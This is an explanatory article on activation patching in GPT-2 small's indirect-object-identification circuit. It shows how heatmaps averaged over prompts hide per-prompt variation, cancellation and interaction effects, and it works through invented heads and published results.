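# Differences between prompts that averaged activation patching heatmaps hide

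## Activation patching and the averaged heatmap

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network affect a particular output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and stores its activations, the numbers its internal parts produce. The researcher then runs the model on a slightly different prompt and replaces one part's activation with the stored one. If the output changes a lot, that part matters for whatever distinguishes the two prompts. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does in terms of its internal parts. "Causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" are other names for it or for close variants.

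Researchers usually repeat the experiment over many pairs of prompts and show the average results as a heatmap, in which each cell represents one part of the model and a stronger colour means a larger average effect. A part that contributes about the same amount on every prompt can have the same average, and so the same colour, as a part that contributes a great deal on a few prompts and almost nothing on the others.

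### The model and the task

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the experiments below, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by one MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then copies information mostly from the positions with high weights, which it is said to "attend" to. An MLP block processes each position separately. Heads and MLP blocks both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives higher probability to next tokens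 with higher logits. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can patch, usually a head or an MLP block.

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Success is measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises the logits of all names equally cancels out. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if the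 right name beats every other token, not just the other name.

### One patching experiment

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that accompanies a software library for this kind of work, contains the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". That is the clean prompt, and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt is identical except that Mary does the giving, so the answer becomes "John". The experiment takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

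1. In the clean run the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher stores the activations. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.34.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes the corrupted prompt. The same subtraction now gives −3.20, because the model favours "John".
3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component with its stored clean output. The model computes everything after that point as normal.

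The per-prompt effect of component c on prompt pair i is the change that the patch brings about:

s(c, i) = logit difference in the patched run − logit difference in the corrupted run

Suppose patching one head raises the logit difference from −3.20 to −1.20, an effect of 2.00. Most researchers divide the effect by the distance between the corrupted and clean runs, here 6.54, which gives 0.31. On this scale, 0 means no change, 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the patch lowered the logit difference. Scores near 0.5 need careful interpretation on IOI because, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, the two prompts mirror each other. A patch that only removed the model's preference between the names would bring the logit difference to zero and score about 0.5.

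Denoising puts clean activity into a corrupted run, while noising puts corrupted activity into a clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls. A component can have a large effect in one direction and none in the other, even on the same pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the difference with two imaginary circuits. If the output needs both components A and B, denoising A doesn't restore the behaviour because B is still corrupted, but noising A breaks it. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A does no harm because B still works. Denoising therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

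The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Patching can only detect components whose activity differs between the two prompts. Both prompts in the shops example are in English, mention the same two people in the same order and call for a name next, so a component that detects any of these shared features has similar activations in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Zhang and Nanda found that patching missed most of the three heads that copy the answer to the output when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, as in the shops example. Almost every variant of the method found all three heads when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

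### From single effects to a heatmap

The notebook uses eight prompts: four sentence frames, each written once with either person as the giver, so that every prompt serves as the corrupted version of its twin. All eight are fifteen tokens long, which lets a column of the heatmap stand for the same grammatical slot throughout. To map the residual stream, the code patches one layer and one position at a time, runs all eight corrupted prompts, and averages. With twelve layers and fifteen positions that makes 180 cells. The number behind each cell is the mean effect,

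S(c) = [s(c, 1) + s(c, 2) + … + s(c, n)] / n

where n is the number of prompt pairs. A second heatmap has one cell for each of the 144 heads, with layers down one side and head numbers along the other. Here the code replaces a head's output at every position at once.

In the residual-stream map, nearly all the effect in the early layers is at the second mention of the subject ("John" in the shops prompt). Around layers 7 and 8 it moves to the final token, and the other positions contribute next to nothing. The axis labels show only the words of the first prompt, although the colours average over all eight. The notebook calls this an "abuse of notation".

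The function that computes the logit difference can return one value per prompt, and the notebook prints these values for the unpatched model. They range from 1.72 to 5.77, with a mean of 3.55. In the patching loops, the same function returns only the mean, so the heatmap doesn't show the effects on individual prompts. The code also averages before rescaling, dividing the average change by the average distance between clean and corrupted runs, which is 7.10. The distance for individual pairs ranges from about 6.5 to 8.4, so pairs with a larger distance count for somewhat more than they would if the code rescaled each pair before averaging.

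Heatmaps are often averaged over many more prompts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Meng, Bau and colleagues, did much to popularize the averaged heatmap. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's tokens and measured the probability of the right answer instead of a logit difference. They defined an "indirect effect" for a single statement, then averaged it over 1,000 statements. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces these averaged maps on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and uses them to choose which layers to edit (3 to 10) when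 changing a stored fact.

Averaging reduces the effect of quirks in the wording of any single pair of prompts. Nanda gives the example that "John" is a more common token than "Mary", and a fixed bias near the end of GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", roughly a third of a typical logit difference on the task. A researcher who looked only at prompts with the answer "John" would therefore overestimate the model's skill at IOI. Averaging each prompt with a version whose answer is the other name cancels this bias exactly, and adding more prompts reduces the effect of quirks that nobody thought to control for. One averaged map is also easier to read than 500 separate ones, and researchers usually want to describe the task rather than one sentence.

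An average over prompts describes only those prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, likewise says that a successful patch shows the patched state to be causally relevant for the behaviour "on the tested distribution".

### The IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out some behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit for IOI with 26 attention heads in seven classes, and later work on differences between prompts often returns to it. The table lists each head by layer and head number, both counted from zero, and describes the roles using the example about Mary and John at the store.

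| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the next position, so that the word after the first "John" carries a trace of "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, attending from the second "John" to the word after the first |
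| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final position and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final position to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" as well, but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little in the intact model, but compensate once a researcher disables the name movers |

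Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Their prompts came from fifteen sentence templates, each in two versions. If A is the name to predict and B is the repeated name, a BABA prompt introduces the pair as "B and A" and an ABBA prompt as "A and B". The example about the store is ABBA, and the clean prompt about the shops is BABA. The averages included both orders, although one may be easier for the model than the other. In all four of the notebook's sentence frames, the BABA version has the higher logit difference.

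Wang and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, giving sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, and the sentence no longer has a single plausible answer. This corruption removes more information than the swap in the shops example, because it also removes the duplication itself. They worked in the noising direction and used path patching, a refinement that lets the replaced activity affect only a chosen later component and so separates direct from indirect influence. They traced back from the logits, looking at each step for heads with a large effect on the logit difference averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

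### Choosing a circuit from averages

Wang and colleagues selected heads partly by inspection. Later methods often apply a fixed rule to the mean effects, which produces a pooled circuit, a single circuit for the whole dataset. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its mean effect over 500 prompts is at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. When they measured effects by probability, the average across heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so negative name mover 11.10, at −0.022, was not detected. It was detected when they used logit difference. *APP* (2025), which speeds up path patching by first discarding unpromising heads, builds its reference circuits with a similar threshold. These rules use the standard deviation across heads and don't account for how much each head's effect varies from prompt to prompt.

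Faithfulness, the usual check on a finished circuit, is also averaged over prompts. It measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when the researcher ablates everything outside it, that is, replaces the outside activity with something uninformative. Wang and colleagues used average activations from the prompts with three unrelated names, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is the source of the often-cited 87%. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of models' errors in balancing parentheses, counts a circuit as faithful if it scores 0.9 on average across the test set. A circuit could pass such a test while scoring well above the threshold on some prompts and well below it on others.

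### Attribution patching

Patching every component separately is slow. It takes one run per component for each prompt, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes, so 500 prompts and 144 heads require 72,000 runs. Nanda introduced attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch instead of running it. It multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the logit difference, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes with that activation. Scoring every component on a prompt pair then takes only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Nanda found the estimate good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block, where a patch makes too large a change for a linear approximation. Edge attribution patching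 (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it because it is fast. In preliminary tests for *Failure by Interference*, however, EAP and similar approximations did not yield circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so the study went back to patching components one by one.

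## What a mean effect can conceal

Heatmaps and pooled circuits are both based on the mean effect, S(c). It is easiest to see what this mean can hide by using invented numbers, because real heads tend to mix several patterns at once.

### Three invented heads

Suppose a researcher patches three heads on 100 IOI prompts, 50 ABBA and 50 BABA. Head A has an effect of 0.6 on every prompt. Head B has an effect of 3.0 on 20 prompts and none on the other 80. Head C raises the logit difference by 1.5 on every ABBA prompt and lowers it by 1.5 on every BABA prompt.

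| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Share of prompts with an effect above 0.5 | 100% | 20% | 50% |

On a heatmap, A and B get the same colour and C doesn't show up. But disabling Head B would change nothing on 80 prompts and have a very large effect on the other 20, compared with GPT-2 small's mean logit difference of only 3.56 on the task. A head that boosted whichever name came first would behave like Head C if the corrupted prompts used unrelated names, because the first name is the right answer in an ABBA prompt and the wrong one in a BABA prompt.

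The median separates Head A from Head B, but it is zero for any component that has no effect on more than half of the prompts, so it hides Head B's effect. It is also zero for Head C, because the two middle values are −1.5 and 1.5. The mean absolute effect ignores signs, so it shows that Head C is the strongest of the three, but it is the same for Heads A and B.

Only the standard deviation and the share above a threshold separate all three heads. The standard deviation measures how much the effects vary, but not how they are distributed. A head with normally distributed effects could have the same mean (0.6) and standard deviation (1.2) as Head B, but its effect would exceed 0.5 on about 53% of prompts instead of 20%. The share above a threshold distinguishes these two heads, but it depends on the threshold chosen. For example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduces Head A's share from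 100% to 0%.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to make attribution patching more reliable, addresses cancellation like that in Head C. It defines a component's true contribution as the size of its mean effect, which is zero for Head C. When it estimates contributions with gradients, however, it takes the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging, so positive and negative effects can't offset each other and Head C would score 1.5.

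The mean absolute effect, which ignores signs, can be high even when a head's effects are only random scatter around zero. As the researcher adds prompts, the mean effect shrinks towards zero, but the mean absolute effect doesn't. If the scatter is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean absolute effect settles at about 1.2, not far below Head C's score. A high mean absolute effect with a mean near zero is therefore a reason to look at the individual prompts, but it doesn't by itself show that they fall into two groups.

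Adding prompts won't distinguish Head A from Head B either. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, Head B's mean would still be 0.6. Confidence intervals and bootstrap resampling show how precise the estimate of that mean is.

### How much spread a minority effect produces

Dividing the standard deviation by the absolute value of the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which allows comparison between effects on different scales. If a component has either no effect or the same fixed effect on each prompt, the coefficient depends only on how often the effect occurs.

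Suppose a component has effect a on a fraction p of the prompts and no effect on the rest. Then:

- mean = pa
- mean of the squared effects = pa²
- variance = pa² − (pa)² = a²p(1 − p)
- standard deviation = a√(p(1 − p))
- coefficient of variation = a√(p(1 − p)) / pa = √((1 − p)/p)

The size of the effect cancels out of the coefficient of variation, which is 0.5 for a component that acts on 80% of prompts, 1 at 50%, 2 at 20% (Head B) and 3 at 10%. It is 0 for Head A and undefined for Head C, whose mean is zero. A mean close to zero can make the coefficient huge even if all the component's effects are tiny.

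The formula can also be reversed to give a lower bound on the fraction of prompts that a component affects. For any distribution of effects with a non-zero mean and a coefficient of variation CV, that fraction is at least 1/(1 + CV²). A coefficient of 0.5 thus guarantees some effect on at least 80% of prompts. A component that affects only a minority of prompts must have a coefficient above 1, but a component that affects every prompt can also have a coefficient above 1 if its effects vary in sign.

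### What a cutoff removes

The same two quantities, a and p, decide whether a component enters a pooled circuit. If the selection rule keeps components with a mean effect of at least t, it drops the all-or-nothing component whenever pa < t, that is, whenever

p < t/a

To pass a cutoff of 0.5 on the mean effect, a head whose effect is 3.0 on the prompts where it acts must act on at least one prompt in six. Head B passes because it acts on 20 of the 100 prompts. If the researcher had happened to write only 10 such prompts out of 100, the mean would have been 0.3 and the head would have been left out, even though the model was the same.

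Rules without an explicit cutoff work the same way. If a method keeps the 500 highest-scoring connections, the cutoff is the score of the 500th. When Zhang and Nanda measured effects by probability, their rule of two standard deviations put the upper cutoff at about 0.033. To reach it, a head that raised the probability of the right name by 0.3, a large amount, on some prompts and had no effect on the rest would have to do so on 11% of the prompts, or 55 of their 500.

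An averaged faithfulness test might not reveal that a circuit is missing a head. Suppose the missing head adds 3.0 to the logit difference on 10% of prompts and the circuit is otherwise perfect. The circuit's mean logit difference falls by about 0.3 from 3.56, which is still roughly 92% of the full model's and enough to pass a test that requires 90%.

The mix of prompts in a dataset can also create a mean effect. Head C has a mean effect of zero only because the two name orders are equally common. With 70 ABBA prompts and 30 BABA prompts, its mean would be 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.6, and all three heads would have the same colour in the heatmap.

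### Splitting the variance between subgroups

Where a researcher suspects that some property of the prompts matters, such as the order of the names, the variance of the per-prompt effects splits exactly into two parts. Let subgroup g contain a share w_g of the prompts, with mean effect m_g and variance v_g, and let m be the overall mean. Then

total variance = Σ w_g v_g + Σ w_g (m_g − m)²

The first sum is the variance within subgroups and the second is the variance between them. Head C's total variance is 1.5² = 2.25. When the prompts are split by name order, Head C's effect is constant within each half, so the variance is entirely between the subgroups, and name order accounts for all of it.

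Head B's variance is 1.44, and how much of it lies between the ABBA and BABA subgroups depends on which 20 prompts the head affects. If those prompts are evenly divided between ABBA and BABA, both subgroups have a mean of 0.6 and none of the variance lies between them. If all 20 are ABBA prompts, the subgroup means are 1.2 and 0, and the between-subgroup variance is 0.36, a quarter of the total. Name order is then relevant but can't be the whole explanation, because the other 30 ABBA prompts show no effect. Grouping the prompts by a property that exactly those 20 share would put all 1.44 between the subgroups.

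A small between-subgroup part is therefore evidence against one way of dividing the prompts, but a better division may exist. A large part can also mislead, because any division explains some of the variation by chance. If n prompts are divided at random into G subgroups, the between-subgroup share averages (G − 1)/(n − 1). With 100 prompts, that is about 1% for two subgroups but 14% for fifteen, the number of sentence templates in the original IOI dataset. If every prompt is its own subgroup, the share is 100%. Methods that cluster prompts by their effects are more prone to this problem because they look for the division that fits best.

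### Averaging percentages and dividing averages

Researchers often express a result as a percentage of the full model's logit difference, so they must choose whether to average or divide first. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.2 on two prompts, and a circuit gives 3 on the first and −0.2 on the second.

- Dividing the averages gives (3 − 0.2)/(4 + 0.2) = 2.8/4.2, or 67%.
- Averaging the percentages gives (75% − 100%)/2, or −12.5%.

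According to the first figure the circuit does most of the model's work, and according to the second it does worse than nothing.

Dividing averages gives a weighted average of the per-prompt percentages, with each prompt weighted by the full model's logit difference. In the example, the first prompt gets 95% of the weight and the second gets 5%, whereas averaging the percentages weights them equally. The two methods nearly agree if every prompt has a similar logit difference. Whether you divide or average first therefore makes little difference in the TransformerLens notebook, where all pairs have a similar distance between clean and corrupted runs. It matters when some prompts have logit differences close to zero.

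Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both calculations on the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had divided averages to get their 87%. When Miller and colleagues averaged percentages on the same kind of test, the scores were substantially higher, the opposite of what happened in the example above. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and such extreme values can raise or lower an average of percentages.

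*The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of how language models do arithmetic and check their results, averages percentages. Its search adds connections to the circuit until the circuit's average is between 99% and 101%. The individual percentages can still be far from 100%, since scores of 50% and 150% average 100%.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue for dividing averages. Circuit-finding methods usually add up raw scores across prompts before choosing connections, so a measure that also adds up raw changes tests the circuit on the quantity the method selected for. They also found that the most extreme percentages tend to come from prompts where the full model's output barely differs between the corrupted and clean versions. Dividing by that small change turns a small discrepancy into an enormous percentage. In the two-prompt example,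 the circuit misses the model's logit difference by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.4 on the second, but the second has a far worse percentage.

This is a good argument against averaging percentages, but dividing averages has its own problem. It gives the least weight to the prompts with the smallest logit differences, and those prompts may form a subgroup. In the notebook, the ABBA version of every sentence frame has a lower logit difference than the BABA version, so dividing averages would give ABBA prompts somewhat less weight. Reporting the raw gap for each prompt, in logits, avoids both problems.

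### Averaging over token positions

A heatmap with one column per token position assumes that a position means the same thing in every prompt. Equal length isn't enough to ensure this. These two prompts from the IOI dataset both have 15 tokens in GPT-2's tokenization:

- "Then, Jessica and Elizabeth went to the office. Jessica gave a drink to"
- "Then, Michael and Matthew had a long argument, and afterwards Michael said to"

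The repeated name is the 11th token in the first prompt and the 13th in the second, whose 11th token is "and". If a component has an effect of 2 at the repeated name in both prompts, averaging by position gives an effect of 1 in column 11 and 1 in column 13. The averaged heatmap appears to show two weaker effects in two places, a pattern that neither prompt contains.

One workaround is to ignore positions and give each component or connection a single score for the whole prompt, as most automated methods do. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) identifies two problems with this. Scores of opposite sign at different positions cancel within a single prompt, just as Head C's effects cancel across prompts. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

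They measured both on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking connections in different ways and comparing the top of each list. For cancellation, they ranked connections by the sum of absolute scores over positions, then again after letting positions within each prompt cancel. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Repeating the same ranking on different samples of prompts changed the top 1% by 3.9%, so sampling accounts for little of the difference. For the second problem, they compared ranking by the sum of absolute scores over positions with ranking by the largest one. The difference was 17.5%, against 3.6% for resampling.

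Their remedy is to score connections separately at each position and then line the prompts up by meaning. A schema divides every prompt in a dataset into the same ordered list of labelled spans. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might be the subject span, and in another prompt the two words "Black Plague" would fill that span. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score each connection on each prompt at its actual token positions, including connections that carry information from one position to another.
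2. Add up the scores that fall within the same span, or between the same pair of spans.
3. Average these span-level scores over the prompts and choose a circuit from them.
4. Translate the chosen circuit back into the token positions of each prompt to test its faithfulness.

On the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Every prompt in that dataset has the same layout, so this first comparison needed no schema. For datasets with less regular prompts, Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schemas and apply them. The schemas worked better when the researchers also told Claude which tokens most affected the studied model's output. Claude then separated the century of the starting year from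 its last two digits, as the human-designed schema does, instead of putting all four digits into one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas.

A schema requires its spans to come in the same order in every prompt. ABBA and BABA prompts reverse the two names, so Haklay and colleagues treat them as separate datasets. A schema could cover both by putting the two names in one span, but it would then mix the signals from the right name and the wrong one. Even when positions are aligned, the scores are still averaged over prompts. They keep their signs in step 3, so effects of opposite sign on different prompts can still cancel.

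### Measured spread in GPT-2 small

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. They patched the connections of GPT-2 small one at a time on each prompt, replacing the clean value with the corrupted one. They count 32,491 connections, and each measurement takes two runs, so one prompt needs about 65,000 runs. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. For EAP scores, which approximate the same effects with gradients, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

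Méloux and colleagues are inconsistent about which task these figures describe. They write in the main text that they restricted the experiment to IOI, but they label the accompanying plot Greater-Than. An appendix contains the matching plot for IOI, and their list of limitations names both tasks. The value of 0.5 most likely belongs to Greater-Than, because it accompanies that plot. They report in both captions that EAP has the higher coefficient.

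They conclude that a connection's effect is highly variable and "depends highly on the specific input-counterfactual pair", meaning the clean prompt together with its corrupted version. The formulas above allow a closer look at what 0.5 implies. At least three quite different patterns produce it:

- The connection has the same effect on 80% of prompts and none on the other 20%.
- It acts on nearly every prompt with graded strength. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 98% of them have the same sign.
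- It has an effect of 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the remaining 10%, which gives a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

None of these is a component like Head B. A coefficient of 0.5 rules out a connection that acts only on a minority of prompts. It fits a steady role whose strength varies with wording and a real difference in mechanism equally well. It is also compatible with the third pattern, in which a minority of prompts depends on the connection three times as heavily. But 0.5 is the value for typical connections, and others could have much larger coefficients, including any that matter only on a few prompts.

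A coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) above 1 would be consistent with an effect that occurs in only a minority of prompts. But for edge attribution patching (EAP), much of the excess must come from the approximation, since exact patching of the same model gives lower values. EAP scores generally had a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, so the mean must have shrunk proportionally more for the coefficient to rise.

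*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the linear approximation behind gradient-based scores can produce large errors because it misses the curvature of a full-sized patch. Kramár and colleagues describe a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token. A slight change to its inputs hardly moves the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, even though a full patch might redirect the head completely. If this happened on only some prompts, the estimated effects would be near zero on those prompts and roughly right on the rest, and a head with a steady role would look like Head B. Kramár and colleagues reduce the error by recomputing the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. A researcher who finds a minority effect in gradient-based scores would do well to patch that component directly on a few prompts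 of each kind.

Méloux and colleagues also compared circuits built from summed scores, which rank connections in the same order as means, with circuits built from medians. For GPT-2 small on IOI, EAP-IG selected the same 20 connections either way. This suggests that its highest-scoring connections act on most prompts, because using medians would have removed a connection like Head B. The choice made a large difference in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On Greater-Than, summed scores gave a circuit of 16 connections with a Jaccard similarity of 0.57 to a common reference circuit, while medians gave 10 connections with a similarity of 0.09. Effects that occur on only a minority of prompts could explain this difference, but so could noisy scores for connections near the cutoff.

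To make circuits more reproducible, they suggest that future methods could penalize connections whose scores vary a lot across the dataset. If the three invented heads were scored by the mean minus half the standard deviation, Head A would keep its 0.6, Head B would fall to zero and Head C to −0.75. The circuit would be more stable because it would leave out the components whose effects differ between prompts. That is reasonable if the goal is to describe what all prompts have in common, but it would remove components that could help a researcher find subgroups, unless the penalty is applied within each subgroup separately.

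### Plots that keep the spread visible

A researcher who patches directly can keep the per-prompt effects without extra runs, since the model has to process every prompt anyway. For 144 heads and 100 prompts, this means storing 14,400 numbers instead of 144.

A useful first look is a scatter plot with one dot per component, with mean effect on one axis and standard deviation on the other. Méloux and colleagues plot connections this way. Heads A and B are clearly separated on this plot, and Head C, which is blank on a heatmap, stands out because it has the largest spread. The plot can't show why a component's effect varies, so the next step is to look at the distribution of effects across prompts for each component that stands out.

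A strip plot shows each prompt's effect as one dot. Head A's dots form a single pile at 0.6, Head B's form a large pile at zero and a small one at 3.0, and Head C's form two equal piles on either side of zero. Colouring the dots by name order would immediately show why Head C has two piles. It would help with Head B only if the 20 prompts in the small pile differed from the rest in name order. With thousands of prompts the dots overlap and a histogram is easier to read, though bins that are too wide can merge two piles into one.

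Box plots are a poor substitute. A standard box covers the middle half of the values, so Head C's box would run from −1.5 to 1.5 with a median of zero, the same as the box for a head with effects spread evenly between −3 and 3. Head B's box would collapse to a line at zero, with its 20 important prompts drawn as outliers. Some plots omit outliers. Miller and colleagues, for example, leave the most extreme ones out of their box plots of how faithfulness varies between prompts.

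The plot most similar to the ordinary heatmap is a matrix with one row per prompt and one column per component, where each cell shows the effect of patching that component on that prompt. Averaging each column gives the usual heatmap values. The order of the rows affects which patterns are visible. Head C's column changes colour halfway down if the 50 ABBA prompts are above the 50 BABA prompts, but it looks like noise if the rows are in random order. The matrix also shows whether several components are active on the same prompts, which plots of a single component cannot show. If five heads each act on 20 prompts in 100, they might all act on the same 20 or each on a different 20.

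Wu and colleagues use a related plot with prompts on both axes, where each cell shows how much the circuits found for two prompts overlap. When they sorted the prompts by sentence template, those for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small formed two blocks. Circuits overlapped substantially within each block but hardly at all between blocks.

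## Why a component's effect depends on the prompt

The effect of patching a component can vary between prompts even if the component does the same thing every time, because the effect also depends on what the rest of the model does on each prompt.

Suppose that two heads, A and B, can each supply the right answer. (They have nothing to do with the invented heads of the previous section.) Their activities, a and b, are 1 when they supply it and 0 when they don't, and a second copy of the answer adds nothing:

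output = min(1, a + b)

On a prompt where only head A is active, removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. On a prompt where both heads are active, removing A leaves the output at 1, even though A does the same thing on both prompts.

If 20 of 100 prompts are of the first kind and 80 are of the second, a strip plot of A's effects has a small cluster at 1 and a large one at 0. A works on all 100 prompts, and the difference between the two kinds is in B, but a researcher could easily conclude from the plot that A works on only a fifth of the prompts.

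### What noising and denoising measure

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that doesn't. For a component M and one pair of prompts, let Y be the logit difference. Y(clean, M corrupted) is the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with M's output taken from the corrupted one.

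- The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures: PIE = Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(corrupted).
- The natural indirect effect is what noising measures: NIE = Y(clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted).
- The interaction is the gap between them: INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M clean) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted).

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT, exactly, on every pair. In the toy case, if both heads are inactive on the corrupted prompt, the values for head A are:

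| | Only A active on the clean prompt | A and B both active |
|---|---|---|
| Y(clean) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(clean, A corrupted) | 0 | 1 |
| Y(corrupted) | 0 | 0 |
| Y(corrupted, A clean) | 1 | 1 |
| PIE | 1 | 1 |
| NIE | 1 | 0 |
| INT | 0 | −1 |

Denoising, unlike noising, gives A the same score on both prompts. But that score, the PIE, also depends on context. It stays the same here only because B is always inactive on the corrupted prompt. If B stayed active there, the corrupted output would already be 1 and denoising A would add nothing.

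INT is negative in this example because B can substitute for A. It is positive when a component depends on other components to have its effect. If the output were min(a, b), so that both heads had to be active, PIE would be 0, NIE 1 and INT +1. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also combine the two directions to tell such arrangements apart, and find that standard circuit discovery often detects only part of an either-or arrangement.

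### Distance and curvature

INT would be zero if the rest of the model simply added up the contributions it received. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by other routes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, that is, how much the effect of one change depends on how far another has already gone. The size of INT therefore can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature in that region.

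The simplest case is a model that multiplies two signals. If both change by 1 between the prompts, INT is 1, and if both change by 2, it is 4. Transformers have many sources of curvature, including attention heads, whose attention shifts less in response to a given change once it is almost entirely on one token. Each pair of prompts has its own δ_M and δ_B and covers a different part of the curve, so INT can vary from pair to pair even though the weights are fixed. INT is still small for prompts that are far apart if the model is nearly linear between them.

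These distances depend heavily on the choice of corruption. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mostly paired each IOI prompt with one that had three unrelated names in the same template. Noising and denoising then rank the 26 heads of the IOI circuit very differently, with a rank correlation of only about 0.17 based on the published means. With symmetric token replacement, which swaps a token for a similar one, as in the shops example, INT almost disappears and the two rankings nearly match.

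The corrupted prompt that produces this agreement also keeps all four induction heads out of the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second under noising when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names instead. A repeated name in both prompts would explain why the heads drop out, since patching can't detect what the prompts have in common.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The experiment used 1,000 prompt pairs and GPT-2 small. These are the mean effects for some of the heads, in logits:

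| Head | Class | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

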